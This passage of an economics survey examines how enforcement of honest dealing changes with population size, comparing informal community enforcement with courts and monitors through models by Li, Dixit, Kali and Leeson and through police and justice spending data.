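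Mahoney and Sanchirico see a deeper difficulty, which they call the counterfactual problem. The rule deters cheating only if people expect everyone to keep following it after someone breaks it, but the breach itself shows that not everyone does. A bystander might reasonably wonder whether others will punish those who fail to punish. Mahoney and Sanchirico conclude that law is needed to sustain cooperation, not just to help people settle on it initially. This conclusion goes further than the models, in which expectations are assumed to survive a breach.

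### Records

To apply "defect for deviate", people must be able to tell unprovoked cheating from punishment. A record that lists only a person's own past actions does not distinguish them. If the farmer cheats a known cheat, his record looks the same as if he had cheated an honest partner.

This is why payoffs matter so much in the models of individual records by Takahashi, by Heller and Mohlin, and by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky. The loss from a black mark must be larger than the gain from cheating an honest partner, or nobody would be honest. It must also be smaller than the gain from cheating a cheat, or nobody would punish. Both conditions can hold only if cheating a cheat brings the larger gain, which it does not in the running example. Pei draws the general lesson from these models that cooperation is easier when one person's honesty makes honesty more attractive to the partner.

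Richer records avoid the difficulty. If a record also shows whom the farmer was dealing with and what that partner had done before, later partners can excuse a justified punishment. If the records are reliable, cooperation is then possible even in the models with infinitely many people, where no two strangers meet again.

People can evade a bad record by starting a new one. Wolitzky describes a model by Friedman and Resnick in which traders can rejoin an online market under another name. Newcomers must then accept poor terms for a while, much as new partners do when they start small.

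Tampering with records does more damage. In Pei's model, people can delete entries from their own record before the next partner sees it, and those who live long enough almost never cooperate. They can always keep their current record by deleting new entries, so their prospects never get worse, and only the hope of better prospects can make them honest. But prospects cannot improve for ever. In the running example, a person's future is never worth more than 60, the value of cheating an honest partner in every period. Each honest deal must raise that value by slightly more than 1, so a person can be honest at most 57 times, even in a life of 10,000 periods. A similar argument applies if people can add false entries and the genuine ones contain errors.

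Honest errors limit cooperation too, even when nobody can alter the records. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, build on the model of Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky. Partners see each other's whole history of successful and failed deals. A deal always fails if either side cheats, but it sometimes fails when both are honest. Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider only arrangements in which two partners never both cheat if both being honest would also be an equilibrium and would leave both better off. The best such arrangement is a forgiving kind of contagion, in which each failed deal carries some chance of making a person a permanent outcast. Anyone who meets an outcast has a failed deal added to their own record, which may make them an outcast too.

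In the running example, their formula implies that long-lived people can achieve at most 88 per cent of the payoff from universal honesty if 5 per cent of honest deals fail, and at most 69 per cent if 10 per cent fail. If more than one in nine fails, cooperation is impossible. These losses exclude the value of the failed deals themselves. Errors also harm fixed partnerships, but less, because a failure there cannot turn innocent outsiders into outcasts.

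The temptation to cheat matters as much as the error rate. If full measure costs 0.5 instead of 1, people can get up to 94 per cent of the full payoff when 10 per cent of honest deals fail, and some cooperation is possible until 44 per cent fail. Fudenberg and Wolitzky infer that communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job, while fixed partnerships work better where cheating is more tempting.

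## What enforcement costs per person as the population grows

As the population grows, how much each person pays for courts and police depends on the mix of fixed and variable costs. A fixed cost, such as drafting a law, is the same however many people the system covers. A variable cost, such as hearing disputes, rises with the number of people or deals.

### Rules and relations

Li (2003) argues in *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance* that law and personal dealings have opposite cost structures. Under the law, people make explicit, standardised contracts that an impartial state enforces. This has a large fixed cost, because a legislature must draft the law, courts must interpret it and officials must carry it out. Each additional contract then costs almost nothing to enforce, because it has a standard form and the police are already on standby.

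Under relations, people rely on what they know about each other. Li's category covers bilateral and community enforcement, as well as countries where political connections decide court cases. Relations need little more than basic public order, so their initial cost is low. But a firm's manager must screen, test and monitor every partner, and cannot delegate this work because the knowledge is personal and hard to pass on. The firm deals with the manager's brothers first, then cousins, then people from the same town or school, and finally strangers, who cost the most to check.

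In a hypothetical example, a firm spends 0.1 per period checking its first partner, 0.2 checking its second, 0.3 checking its third and so on, while rules cost it 10 per period however many partners it has.

| Partners | Average cost per partner under relations | Average cost per partner under rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.55 | 0.20 |

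Relations are cheaper than rules for up to 13 partners and more expensive from 14 on. Li draws curves of this shape but does not estimate where they cross. Li cites Toyota's association of parts suppliers as evidence that firms avoid the cost of new partners. The association had about 156 member firms in 1973 and had lost only three by 1984. So few departures fit the theory, but they do not show how much a new partner would have cost.

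Two partners can punish each other for anything they both observe, but a court can act only on what an outsider can verify. A firm that switches from bilateral to legal enforcement may therefore spend less per partner but lose some agreements that no court could enforce.

A legal system also doesn't appear as soon as it would be cheaper, because it must be paid for before it brings any benefits, which may never come. Courts also depend on accountants, auditors and credit-rating agencies, which take a long time to develop. Li partly blames this delay for the Asian financial crisis of 1997, arguing that financial liberalisation brought in newcomers who weakened the old relations between firms, banks and governments before rules were ready to replace them.

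### A legal system for the weaver and the farmer

In Li's figure the market grows because each firm takes on more partners. In the running example everyone makes one deal per period whatever the population, so a fixed cost becomes lighter only when more people share it. Suppose a legal system that deters all cheating costs 1,000 per period plus 0.3 per person. The per-capita enforcement cost is then

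1,000/N + 0.3.

Honest dealing yields 2 per person before this cost, and universal cheating yields 0.

| Population | Each person's share of the fixed cost | Per-capita enforcement cost | Payoff after paying for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.3 | −8.3 |
| 589 | 1.698 | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 1.699 |

Law is better than universal cheating only if 1,000/N + 0.3 is less than 2. N must therefore be more than 1,000/1.7, so the smallest such population is 589, or 590 if everyone needs a partner. In a village of 100, people would be better off if everyone cheated than if they funded a court.

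If law has a fixed cost F and a variable cost v per person, it is worth having only when the population exceeds F/(2 − v). Doubling the fixed cost doubles this minimum population. If v is 2 or more, law is never worth having, because covering each new member costs at least as much as that member gains from honest dealing.

Most of the saving comes while the population is still small. Growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people saves each person 0.9 per period, while growth from 10,000 to a million saves less than 0.1. Enforcement would cost almost the same per person in a country of 1 million as in a country of 50 million.

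With these costs, one court is always cheaper than two. Two courts that each cover 1,000 people cost 1.3 per person, while a single court for all 2,000 costs 0.8. Li therefore describes the enforcement of standard contracts as a natural monopoly, an activity that one supplier can carry out more cheaply than several. This conclusion assumes that the variable cost stays at 0.3 as the court's territory grows.

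### When distance raises the cost

Dixit shows how a central system can become more expensive per trade as it grows. In his model, traders are spread around a circle of circumference C, with D trades per period along each unit of its length, so CD trades take place each period. A monitor checks the trades and reports any cheating, and other traders then shun the cheat. Checking a trade at a social or geographic distance x from the monitor costs φx, where φ is smaller when monitoring is easier. Distant traders cost more to check because the monitor knows less about them and because, having less to lose if caught, they put more effort into cheating cleverly.

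With a single monitor, distances range evenly from 0 to C/2 and average C/4. The average trade therefore costs φC/4 to check, and the total is

CD × φC/4 = φDC²/4.

If more traders settle along the same circle, D rises but the cost per trade stays at φC/4. If the circle grows instead, the cost per trade rises in proportion to C.

Dixit's alternative is to divide the circle into M markets, each with a monitor at its centre. Traders can still deal across the whole circle. The average distance to a monitor falls to C/(4M), which reduces the total cost of checking to φDC²/(4M). But the monitors now have to tell one another about cheats. Each exchanges messages with a central coordinator at a cost of ψC, where ψ is small if communication is easy and C appears because a larger circle puts the monitors further from the centre. The total is

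φDC²/(4M) + ψCM.

More markets make checking cheaper and communication dearer. The product of the two terms does not depend on M, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when

M = ½ × √(φDC/ψ).

Each term is then half of √(φψD) × C^(3/2), so the whole two-tier system costs √(φψD) × C^(3/2). Dividing by the CD trades gives a cost per trade of √(φψC/D). Two tiers are cheaper than one if

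√(φψC/D) < φC/4.

Squaring both sides and multiplying by 16D/(φC) gives φDC > 16ψ. When φDC = 16ψ, the best number of markets is two, and the gain from splitting the circle just equals the cost.

The table sets φ and ψ to 1, in arbitrary units of cost.

| Circumference C | Density D | Trades per period | Cost per trade, one monitor | Best number of markets | Cost per trade, two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
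| 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

At a circumference of 16, both systems cost 64 in total. At 100, a single monitor costs 2,500, while five local monitors with a coordinator cost 1,000. The two-tier system's cost per trade still rises from 4 to 10. In the last two rows, the population is four times as large as in the second row. The two-tier cost per trade doubles from 10 to 20 if the population grew by spreading out, but halves to 5 if it grew by becoming denser. Each trade involves two people, so the cost per person is half the cost per trade.

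Greater density helps the two-tier system because a market's reports to the coordinator do not get longer when it handles more trades. When nobody cheats, every report amounts to "all is well". Dixit also finds, using other cost formulas, that the two-tier system handles density better as long as communication costs rise less steeply with density than monitoring costs do. He is less confident about distance, where the answer depends on whether better technology reduces the cost of sending news while detecting cheating still depends on local knowledge.

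Dixit finds that adding a fixed cost for each monitor to the model makes little proportional difference when the circle is large. It matters more in a small circle. With a fixed cost of 100 and φ and D still at 1, a single monitor costs 100/C + C/4 per trade. This is 21.25 at a circumference of 5, falls to a minimum of 10 at 20, and rises to 26 at 100. The cost per trade is U-shaped because the savings from sharing the fixed cost outweigh the added cost of distance at first, but not later.

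### The diamond bourses

Dixit took the two-tier idea from the diamond trade, as described in Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). At the time, the World Federation of Diamond Bourses linked twenty trading clubs, and the New York club had 2,000 members. Each club arbitrated disputes among its own members and passed on the names of dealers who ignored its rulings. The other clubs had to enforce those rulings as far as local law allowed.

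The clubs had few disputes or defaults to report. The New York club received about 150 complaints a year, and only 30 to 40 of them went to judgment. Dixit guesses that its members made hundreds of thousands of deals a year and that fewer than ten dealers refused to pay. This supports his assumption that the cost of communication hardly depends on the volume of trade.

In the model, a single monitor costs M/2 times as much as a two-tier system, where M is the best number of markets, so the saving from a second tier grows with M. If the best number of bourses were twenty, one monitor for the whole world would cost ten times as much as two tiers. This is only an illustration, because Dixit does not estimate any of the costs, and the number of bourses may reflect history more than cost savings.

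Bernstein does give one figure for the cost of admitting an outsider. A dealer from out of town could enter the New York trading hall only if a member introduced him and took full financial responsibility for his conduct there. In return, the member could charge him 1 per cent of each transaction. A percentage fee like this does not fall as the number of outsiders grows.

The clubs' budgets also leave out part of the cost of keeping dealers honest. Richman, who studied New York's diamond merchants, attributes much of their honesty to family and religious ties. Merchants deal honestly up to their last transaction so that their children can inherit the business, and ultra-Orthodox Jews in the trade value their place in the community too highly to risk it by stealing. A trade without such ties would probably have to spend more on monitoring.

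Local monitoring can also create friction between localities. Dixit warns that a monitor may favour a compatriot over a foreigner and suggests that foreign observers attend hearings. *Arbitration Justice in Absentia* (Even-Zohar, 2008) describes a dispute over the scheduling of a New York hearing at which a panel ordered an absent member of the Israeli exchange to pay $640,000. The Israeli exchange has also moved closer to formal law. According to National Jeweler's *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange*, it brought in a retired judge for larger disputes, partly to increase the legal system's confidence in its arbitration.

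### Measured spending on police and courts

If fixed costs dominated in practice, larger places would spend less per head. American police budgets do not follow this pattern. Goodison (2022), in *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020*, reports the results of a US government survey:

| Residents served | Police budget per resident | Police budget per officer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | $299 | $109,000 |
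| 10,000–24,999 | $278 | $144,000 |
| 25,000–49,999 | $271 | $159,000 |
| 50,000–99,999 | $292 | $179,000 |
| 100,000–249,999 | $321 | $195,000 |
| 250,000–499,999 | $361 | $190,000 |
| 500,000–999,999 | $397 | $189,000 |
| 1 million or more | $485 | $164,000 |

Spending per resident falls by 9 per cent from the smallest places to those with 25,000 to 49,999 people, then rises by 79 per cent from there to the largest cities. The number of officers per resident falls and rises more steeply. Places with fewer than 2,500 residents have 3.8 officers per 1,000 people, those with 50,000 to 249,999 have 1.6, and cities of a million or more have 3.0. Hyland and Davis (2019), in *Local Police Departments, 2016*, found smaller differences in data from four years earlier, with 2.3 officers per 1,000 residents in the smallest and largest places and 1.7 in mid-sized ones.

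Fixed costs probably help explain the left side of the U. A department needs at least one officer, and a village of 260 people with one officer has 3.8 per 1,000 residents. Small departments also use more of their officers for administration. About 11 per cent work mainly in administration in places with fewer than 100,000 residents, compared with 5 per cent in larger places. The saving from growth hardly shows in budgets because the smallest departments spend much less per officer.

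Spending per resident rises in the largest cities because they employ more officers per resident, not because each officer costs more. This resembles Dixit's rising cost of distance, but the survey does not establish why these cities employ more officers. They may have more crime, more visitors or voters who want more policing, and most of their departments run specialised units that few small towns have. New York alone employed more than a third of the officers in the largest-city group in 2016. The figures also omit villages that have no police department and rely on a county sheriff, where a fixed cost would be hardest to bear.

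Over time, however, police numbers can grow more slowly than the population. Hyland and Davis report that the US population grew by 21 per cent between 1997 and 2016, while the number of state and local officers with general policing duties grew by 8 per cent. Officers per 1,000 residents fell from 2.42 to 2.17. Many other things changed in those two decades, so economies of scale may not explain the fall.

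European spending per person on courts, prosecutors and legal aid also shows no clear decline with population. The Council of Europe's *Efficiency and quality of justice in Europe* (2026) puts it at €94.3, up from an average of €85.4 in the 2022 data that Chronicle.lu reported. Rich countries tend to spend more, whatever their size. In Switzerland, Monaco and Luxembourg, spending can exceed €200 (Euronews, 2024). But Ireland, with about 5 million people, spent only €65 in 2022 (Irish Legal News, *Irish justice spending lowest in Europe as percentage of GDP*). Romania, which is poorer and has several times as many people, spent €54.3 in 2025 (ACTMedia, *Romania below the European average for spending on the justice system*, 2026). Under the running example's cost function, population differences between countries of this size would hardly affect spending per person anyway.

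Spending is also a poor test of the theory because larger populations may choose to buy more enforcement. *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation* (Mulligan and Shleifer, 2005) models this choice. Each kind of dispute needs its own rule, which has a fixed cost and a variable cost per dispute. A community adopts a rule if its net benefit per dispute, multiplied by the number of disputes it covers, is at least its fixed cost. The minimum population of 589 came from the same comparison. As the community grows, each existing rule costs less per person, but rules for rarer disputes become worthwhile, so total spending per person can rise or fall.

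Mulligan and Shleifer tested the model by measuring the length of the statutes of 37 US states. A state with twice the population of another has about 24 per cent more law, which means 38 per cent less law per resident. Population seems to matter more than density. Delaware and New York have similar population densities, but New York has nearly ten times as much law.

The pattern is consistent with fixed costs, but Marginal Revolution's *Population predicts regulation* (2021) points out that there are other possible explanations. It also notes that the United States has about ten times as many regulations as Canada and ten times as many people, so regulation per head is about the same in both. A long statute may also cost less to enforce than a short one.

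A small community can avoid part of the fixed cost by copying existing laws, which Mulligan and Shleifer argue is why laws spread from larger to smaller states. In the running example, if copying a neighbour's laws and procedures reduced the fixed cost from 1,000 to 300, the minimum population would fall from 589 to 177.

### Who pays

At 1.3 per person, law is worthwhile for 1,000 people, but they still have to raise the money. Suppose they ask everyone to pay 1.3 voluntarily. If the court will open without the weaver's payment, he can keep his 1.3 and still receive 2 from every honest deal. If everyone reasons this way, there is no court and each person gets 0 instead of 0.7. Li calls this a fiscal externality because a contribution to setting up the system benefits everyone, while the contributor receives only a small part of the benefit.

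Taxes solve the problem by compelling people to pay, and they let a government charge rich people or frequent traders more than others. But the tax collector needs to know who owes what, and Li notes that this requires the same slowly built system of records that courts depend on. Collection therefore adds another fixed cost, which the figure of 1,000 would have to include.

Fees for bringing a case suit the variable cost of hearing disputes, because the people who use the court pay them. They are much less suited to the fixed cost, because effective deterrence leaves few cases to charge for. A town of 1,000 makes 500 deals per period. If one deal in a hundred led to a lawsuit, the fees from five cases would have to cover a total cost of 1,300, or 260 per case. Nobody would pay 260 to recover a loss on a deal worth 2, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter no one. A charge of 2.6 on every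 deal would raise the same amount and cost each trader 1.3 per deal.

European governments use taxes to help people who cannot afford to go to court. Euronews reports that about 11 per cent of justice spending goes to legal aid. The average share is 24 per cent in countries with a GDP of more than €20,000 per person and 3 per cent in poorer ones.

Private clubs can combine these methods. In 1992 new members of the New York diamond club paid $5,000 to join and $1,000 a year in dues, which also gave them access to its trading hall. Anyone who brought a case paid an arbitration fee, but the arbitrators could shift it to the other side or refund it if the parties settled early. The possible refund encouraged parties not to use up the arbitrators' time. The club can collect its dues because it can shut out dealers who do not pay. Police patrols are harder to fund by subscription, since a patrol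 that deters thieves also protects neighbours who paid nothing.

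## When legal enforcement overtakes informal enforcement

A court that does better than universal cheating may still do worse than gossip. To judge it, we need to know how well people would do without it. For the weaver and the farmer, let I(N) be the average payoff in the best informal equilibrium for a population of N, after subtracting what people spend on news or lose through slow starts. A legal system that deters all cheating yields 2 minus its per-capita cost, so law is better when

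per-capita cost of law < 2 − I(N).

The right-hand side is the benefit that law adds. It is 2 if everyone would otherwise cheat, and 0 if people already keep one another honest at no cost. With the costs assumed earlier, the left-hand side is 1,000/N + 0.3, which falls towards 0.3 as the population grows. The right-hand side rises if growth makes informal enforcement fail or become more expensive.

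### The weaver and the farmer at every size

The table gives the average payoff per period under three systems. In the public-news column, everyone hears about an act of cheating with probability exp(−N/200).

| Population | Only victims punish | Public news | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2 | 2 | −24.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | −8.3 |
| 500 | 0 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 590 | 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 728 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
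| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

If only victims punish, honesty fails once there are 40 people, but a court is not worth its cost until there are 589. Everyone therefore gets 0 in populations of 40 to 588. This gap disappears only if the court's fixed cost is below 68, because 40 people could each pay up to 1.7 towards it.

Public news sustains community enforcement until the population reaches 728, when community enforcement fails and law becomes the best system. In a population of 700, law would beat universal cheating, but it would give each person only 0.27, compared with 2 under community enforcement. At 728, the payoff drops from 2 to 0.33, then rises towards 1.7 as the population grows and more people share the fixed cost of law. Better communication delays the drop and makes it smaller. For example, if 400 replaces 200 in the formula,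 community enforcement lasts until the population reaches 1,455, and law then yields 1.01.

With other informal arrangements, the switch to law can come at a much larger population. Truthful, free gossip would keep the payoff at 2 in populations of up to about three million. Lasting partnerships that begin with one period of trust-building yield 1.805 at any population size, which is more than law can yield when its variable cost is 0.3 per person. Law could overtake them only if its variable cost were below 0.195. At 0.1, it would do so once the population passed about 10,500.

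These partnerships do so well partly because every partner in the example is equally valuable. Legal enforcement is more useful when the best deals are with strangers.

### Rising costs and failing incentives

Informal enforcement can also become too expensive while it still works. Suppose news of cheating always reaches everybody, but each person spends 0.003N per period on sending and receiving it. Everyone is honest and gets 2 − 0.003N. Law is cheaper when

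1,000/N + 0.3 < 0.003N,

which holds from a population of 630. At that size, law yields 0.113 and community enforcement yields 0.110.

Community enforcement costs more than law once the population reaches 630, although it could keep people honest in populations of up to 649. Nobody has started to cheat at 630, because a cheat would gain 1 and lose future deals worth 19 × 0.11, or about 2.1, net of the cost of news.

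Rising costs reduce payoffs gradually, so people can move to law while informal enforcement still works. If incentives fail instead, cooperation collapses, perhaps without costs rising first. The remedies also differ. Halving the cost of news in this example would postpone the switch from 630 to 923. In the public-news example, news is already free, so only a better chance of exposure, a longer horizon or a smaller temptation would help.

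Li's cost curves describe the first kind of switch, and Dixit sees rising costs as a limitation of many informal systems. But a larger population can also weaken the incentive to cooperate, because news of cheating is less likely to reach others.

Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, gives a formula that helps to show when this happens. If any two people in a population of n know each other with probability p, the chance that two given people have a common acquaintance is

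1 − (1 − p²)^(n−2).

If people form their acquaintances at random, two residents of a town of 10,000 where everyone knows about 100 others have a 63 per cent chance of sharing at least one acquaintance. In a city of a million where everyone still knows only 100 others, the chance is 1 per cent. For the chance to stay at 63 per cent, each person would have to know 1,000 others, since the number of acquaintances must grow with the square root of the population.

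### A world where distant partners are worth more

Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, combines fading news with a reason to trade with strangers. Traders again live evenly spaced around a circle, now of circumference 2L, so nobody is more than L away from anyone else. Increasing L adds people without changing the density. In each of two periods, traders form random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Three rates describe how distance matters:

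- The chance of meeting someone at distance x is proportional to exp(−αx), so people mostly meet their neighbours.
- If someone cheats, a person at distance y from the victim hears about it with probability exp(−βy).
- The gain from honest trade with someone at distance x is proportional to exp(θx), so distant partners have more to offer.

With α = 1 and θ = 0.5, for instance, a partner at distance 2 is 2.7 times as valuable as a next-door neighbour but about a seventh as likely to be met.

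A trader who cheats in the first period gains immediately, but does worse in the second if the next partner has heard about it. Cheating a distant partner is more tempting because more is at stake and because the news is less likely to reach the cheat's neighbours, whom the cheat will probably meet next. Traders are therefore honest with partners up to some distance X and cheat those further away.

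To find what this honesty is worth, multiply the gain at each distance by the chance of meeting someone there, and add up the results from 0 to X. The average gain per person is

V(X, L) = α / (α − θ) × [1 − exp(−(α − θ)X)] / [1 − exp(−αL)].

Dixit assumes that α > θ > 0. If α were smaller than θ, the average gain from universal honesty would grow without limit as the world expanded.

Universal honesty means that X equals L. With α = 1 and θ = 0.5, the formula then simplifies to

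V(L, L) = 2 / (1 + exp(−L/2)).

This is 1.24 when L is 1, 1.76 when L is 4, and close to 2 in a very large world. Here, unlike in the running example, growth makes honest trade more valuable.

But universal honesty can sustain itself only up to a critical size, L*. At that size, a trader is just indifferent about cheating the person on the opposite side of the circle. Now make the circle slightly larger by inserting newcomers at that far side. They separate two people who used to be next to each other, both at distance L* from the trader. This has two effects:

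- If the trader cheats one of these two people, the other is now less likely to hear of it. Cheating becomes safer, especially if β is large.
- The trader may meet one of the newcomers in the second period. They are the most valuable partners in the world, and cheating puts that deal at risk. Cheating becomes more costly, especially if θ is large.

In Dixit's numerical calculations, the first effect is larger for plausible values. The trader then starts to cheat people at distance L* and some who live slightly closer. Growth therefore causes some people who dealt honestly with each other before the newcomers arrived to stop doing so.

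In a simplified version of the model, let α and β be 1 and θ be 0.5. Suppose someone who cheats a partner at distance x gains 0.458 × exp(x/2), but loses exp(y/2) if the next partner, at distance y, has heard about it. The critical size is then 1. The last column adds outside enforcement that keeps everyone honest at a cost of c = 0.6 per unit of arc.

| L | Honest up to distance | Average gain without outside enforcement | Average gain with outside enforcement |
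|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (everyone) | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 (everyone) | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| Very large | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.40 |

Because the density is constant, the per-capita cost c is the same at every size. Outside enforcement yields V(L, L) − c. It overtakes self-enforcement when L is about 1.7, where both yield 0.80, about a third less than the 1.24 people had at the critical size. The payoff does not return to 1.24 until L is about 5. This is Dixit's result that worlds of intermediate size fare worst.

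Outside enforcement can match the small world's 1.24 only if c is below 0.755, because V(L, L) never exceeds 2. If c is between 0.755 and about 1.48, outside enforcement is the best system in a large world but leaves people worse off than they were in the small one. Above 1.48, it is never worth having. If the critical size were 4 instead of 1, the small world would yield 1.76, and outside enforcement could match that only if c were below 0.24. On his slides, Dixit jokingly calls this the "anti-globalization theorem".

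The running example is the case where θ is 0, so distant partners are no better than near ones and V(L, L) is 1 at every size. Any costly legal system gives people a lower payoff than a small community that enforces honesty for free.

Honesty reaches less far as the world grows, except when β is small relative to θ. In the extreme case, β is 0 and everyone hears about everything. If we raise the temptation so that the critical size is still 1, people are honest up to a distance of 1.32 when L is 2, and up to 1.95 in a very large world. Honesty then reaches further as the world grows, although it no longer covers everyone. The average gain falls to 1.12 when L is 2 but eventually returns to 1.24.

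The outside enforcer in this model only detects and reports cheating. Unlike a court, it has no power to coerce, as Masten and Prüfer (2014) point out in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*. The payoff comparison would be the same for any system that deterred all cheating at a cost of c per person. A real court would also have a fixed cost, which would make law less attractive in small and medium-sized worlds.

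### Gaps without population growth

A similar gap can open when the population stays the same but people start dealing with different partners. In *Social Embeddedness and Economic Governance*, Kali places a fixed number of people on a ring and links each to their nearest neighbours. Each link may then switch to a random person, which becomes more likely as the economy modernises.

At first, a person's acquaintances mostly know one another, so they soon learn about cheating. Random links make it easier to find an ideal trading partner, but they also break up these circles of acquaintances. Once the number of random links passes some threshold, people do better by cheating than by being honest, and trade can collapse before courts or credit bureaus exist to support it.

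Kali finds that in a close-knit economy, harsher punishment from outside institutions helps more than extra information, because people already know who cheated. In a highly modernised economy, extra information helps more because cheats often escape notice.

Kali cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's study of the Orma people of Kenya as evidence. Cooperation among the Orma collapsed as they dealt more with other groups, and formal political and economic institutions only gradually restored it. This sequence fits the model, but one case cannot show how common such gaps in cooperation are.

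A gap can also open between different kinds of deal. In Masten and Prüfer's version of the circle, victims have to decide whether to sue. In their numerical example, damages for cheating are 1.5 × exp(θx), a victim with a valid claim wins with probability 0.45, and suing costs 1. A lawsuit is therefore worthwhile only if

0.675 × exp(θx) ≥ 1.

When θ is 0.5, a deal is large enough to sue over only if the partner is at least 0.79 away, on a circle where the greatest possible distance is 1. Community enforcement can keep the nearest traders honest, but there may be a range of distances in between where neither system works and nobody trades. Lower court fees would narrow this range, even if the number of traders stayed the same.

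### Why law may arrive late

Even when law would make people better off on average, there may be no one with enough reason to create it. Dixit's preliminary paper *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* (2008) studies a population with a few large traders and many small ones. A cheat's gain depends on the victim's size, while the future trade the cheat risks losing depends on the cheat's own size. A small trader may therefore be tempted to cheat a large one, even though traders of equal size are honest with each other. Law adds value by making trade between large and small traders honest.

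Suppose a fifth of traders are large and have three times as much to gain from honest trade as the others. In units where an honest relationship is worth 1 to a small trader, law adds 0.64 per person, of which the large traders receive 0.48 and the small ones 0.16. There are two ways to get it:

- The large traders can pay for everything themselves, which they will do only if law costs less than 0.48 per member of the population.
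- The small traders can vote for law and make everybody pay an equal share. Each small trader has a one-in-five chance of meeting a large one, so each gains 0.20 and will vote for law only if it costs less than that.

If law costs 0.55, it is worth having, but neither group will create it. If better technology gradually reduces the cost, the large traders will create law once the cost falls below 0.48, which is later than would be best for the population as a whole. This assumes that the large traders can agree on how to share the cost. If everybody could bargain together beforehand, they would introduce law as soon as it was worthwhile.

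### States that cost more than they bring

In *Efficient anarchy*, the economist Peter Leeson (2006) argues that some societies do better without a state. He compares the total cost of government with the increase in total wealth that government makes possible, and considers anarchy efficient if the cost is greater. Dividing both totals by the population gives the condition at the start of this section, except that Leeson also counts the cost of reaching collective decisions and providing public goods such as roads.

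The condition can fail because a state would add little. Leeson's example is the Nuer of southern Sudan in the 1930s. Nearly all of them herded cattle and wanted more, so they had little reason to trade with one another. They also kept order informally. A "leopard-skin chief" arbitrated disputes, and the prospect of a feud discouraged theft and violence.

Leeson also stresses that the Nuer were few, but this part of the argument is weaker. Estimates range from about 200,000 to 400,000 people in 11 tribes, so even at the lower figure the average tribe had about 18,000. With the running example's costs, law would cost each of them 0.36, hardly more than in a country of millions. Law would be inefficient for such a tribe only if its added benefit were less than 0.36 per person, so the argument depends on the Nuer having little to gain from law.

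It is also hard to know how much trade a state would have made possible. Leeson accepts that state protection may make people more willing to deal with outsiders, which would increase the benefit of having a state. The Nuer's climate and preference for cattle suggest that the increase would have been small, but they are not enough to estimate its size.

The condition can also fail because government is too expensive. Leeson applies this to the whole world, which had 6.5 billion people when he wrote. He notes that policing 1,000 people costs more than policing ten. The total cost does rise, but whether law is worthwhile depends on the cost per person, which can fall as more people share the fixed costs.

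Leeson's point about diversity is stronger. People with different languages, religions and customs have more trouble agreeing on rules and may need more policing, which can raise the cost per person. Suppose c in the circle model is 0.1 × L instead of a constant 0.6. Law then becomes the best system just above the critical size and yields at most about 1.36, when L is around 4. Once L exceeds about 15, law costs more than it adds, and people do better with the limited honesty they can sustain on their own. A world government could be inefficient for this reason, though Leeson does not estimate its cost.

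Leeson also argues that international traders already do well without a world court. They usually agree to private arbitration, and the International Chamber of Commerce estimates that losing parties comply voluntarily with 90 per cent of its decisions. World exports exceeded $9 trillion in 2003. But national courts can enforce many arbitration awards, so some of this compliance may depend on states. The volume of existing trade also doesn't show how much more there would be under a world court.

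Informal trade can also reach beyond close-knit groups. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* models how strangers use signals to reduce social distance before they trade, drawing on trade between groups in precolonial Africa. Such signals raise I(N) in the condition, which reduces what law can add.

In a reply to Leeson quoted by Econlib (2007), the economist Dani Rodrik argues that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up" to a large economy, because people must be able to observe and punish misconduct, which is difficult when groups are large and members can easily leave. He cites Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources, where such agreements worked well only with clear boundaries and fixed membership. The models support this reasoning when growth makes news less reliable or cheats harder to trace, but not when information remains good as the population grows.

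Rodrik, quoted in Cato Unbound (2007), also observes that no society has become prosperous without a state. This is compatible with Leeson's condition because prosperous societies have many valuable deals to protect, so a state can be worth its cost to them even if it would not have been worth it to the Nuer.

So far the argument has assumed that officials use their power only to enforce honesty. Leeson makes this assumption in *Efficient anarchy* to give the state its best case. If officials also take bribes or seize property, the resulting losses count as a cost of law. *Does Globalization Require Global Gov't* calls these losses "public choice costs". In the running example, law yields 1.6 in a town of 10,000 when officials are honest. If they take more than 1.6 per person, universal cheating is better than law. If an informal system would yield 1.5, law becomes the worse choice once officials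 take more than 0.1 per person.

Somalia is Leeson's main example of a state that did more harm than good. Its government collapsed in 1991, after decades of dictatorship under Mohamed Siad Barre. In *Anarchy Unbound*, Leeson compares 18 measures of welfare from before and after the collapse and finds that 14 clearly improved. For example, infant mortality fell by 24 per cent and extreme poverty fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

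A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the state's collapse from other changes in those years, such as cheaper telephones. It also covers only one government, which was especially predatory. Leeson does not deny that a well-run state would improve on anarchy, but he argues that Somalia could not realistically expect one, so the relevant burden is the one imposed by the government it would actually get.

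## What makes the enforcers enforce

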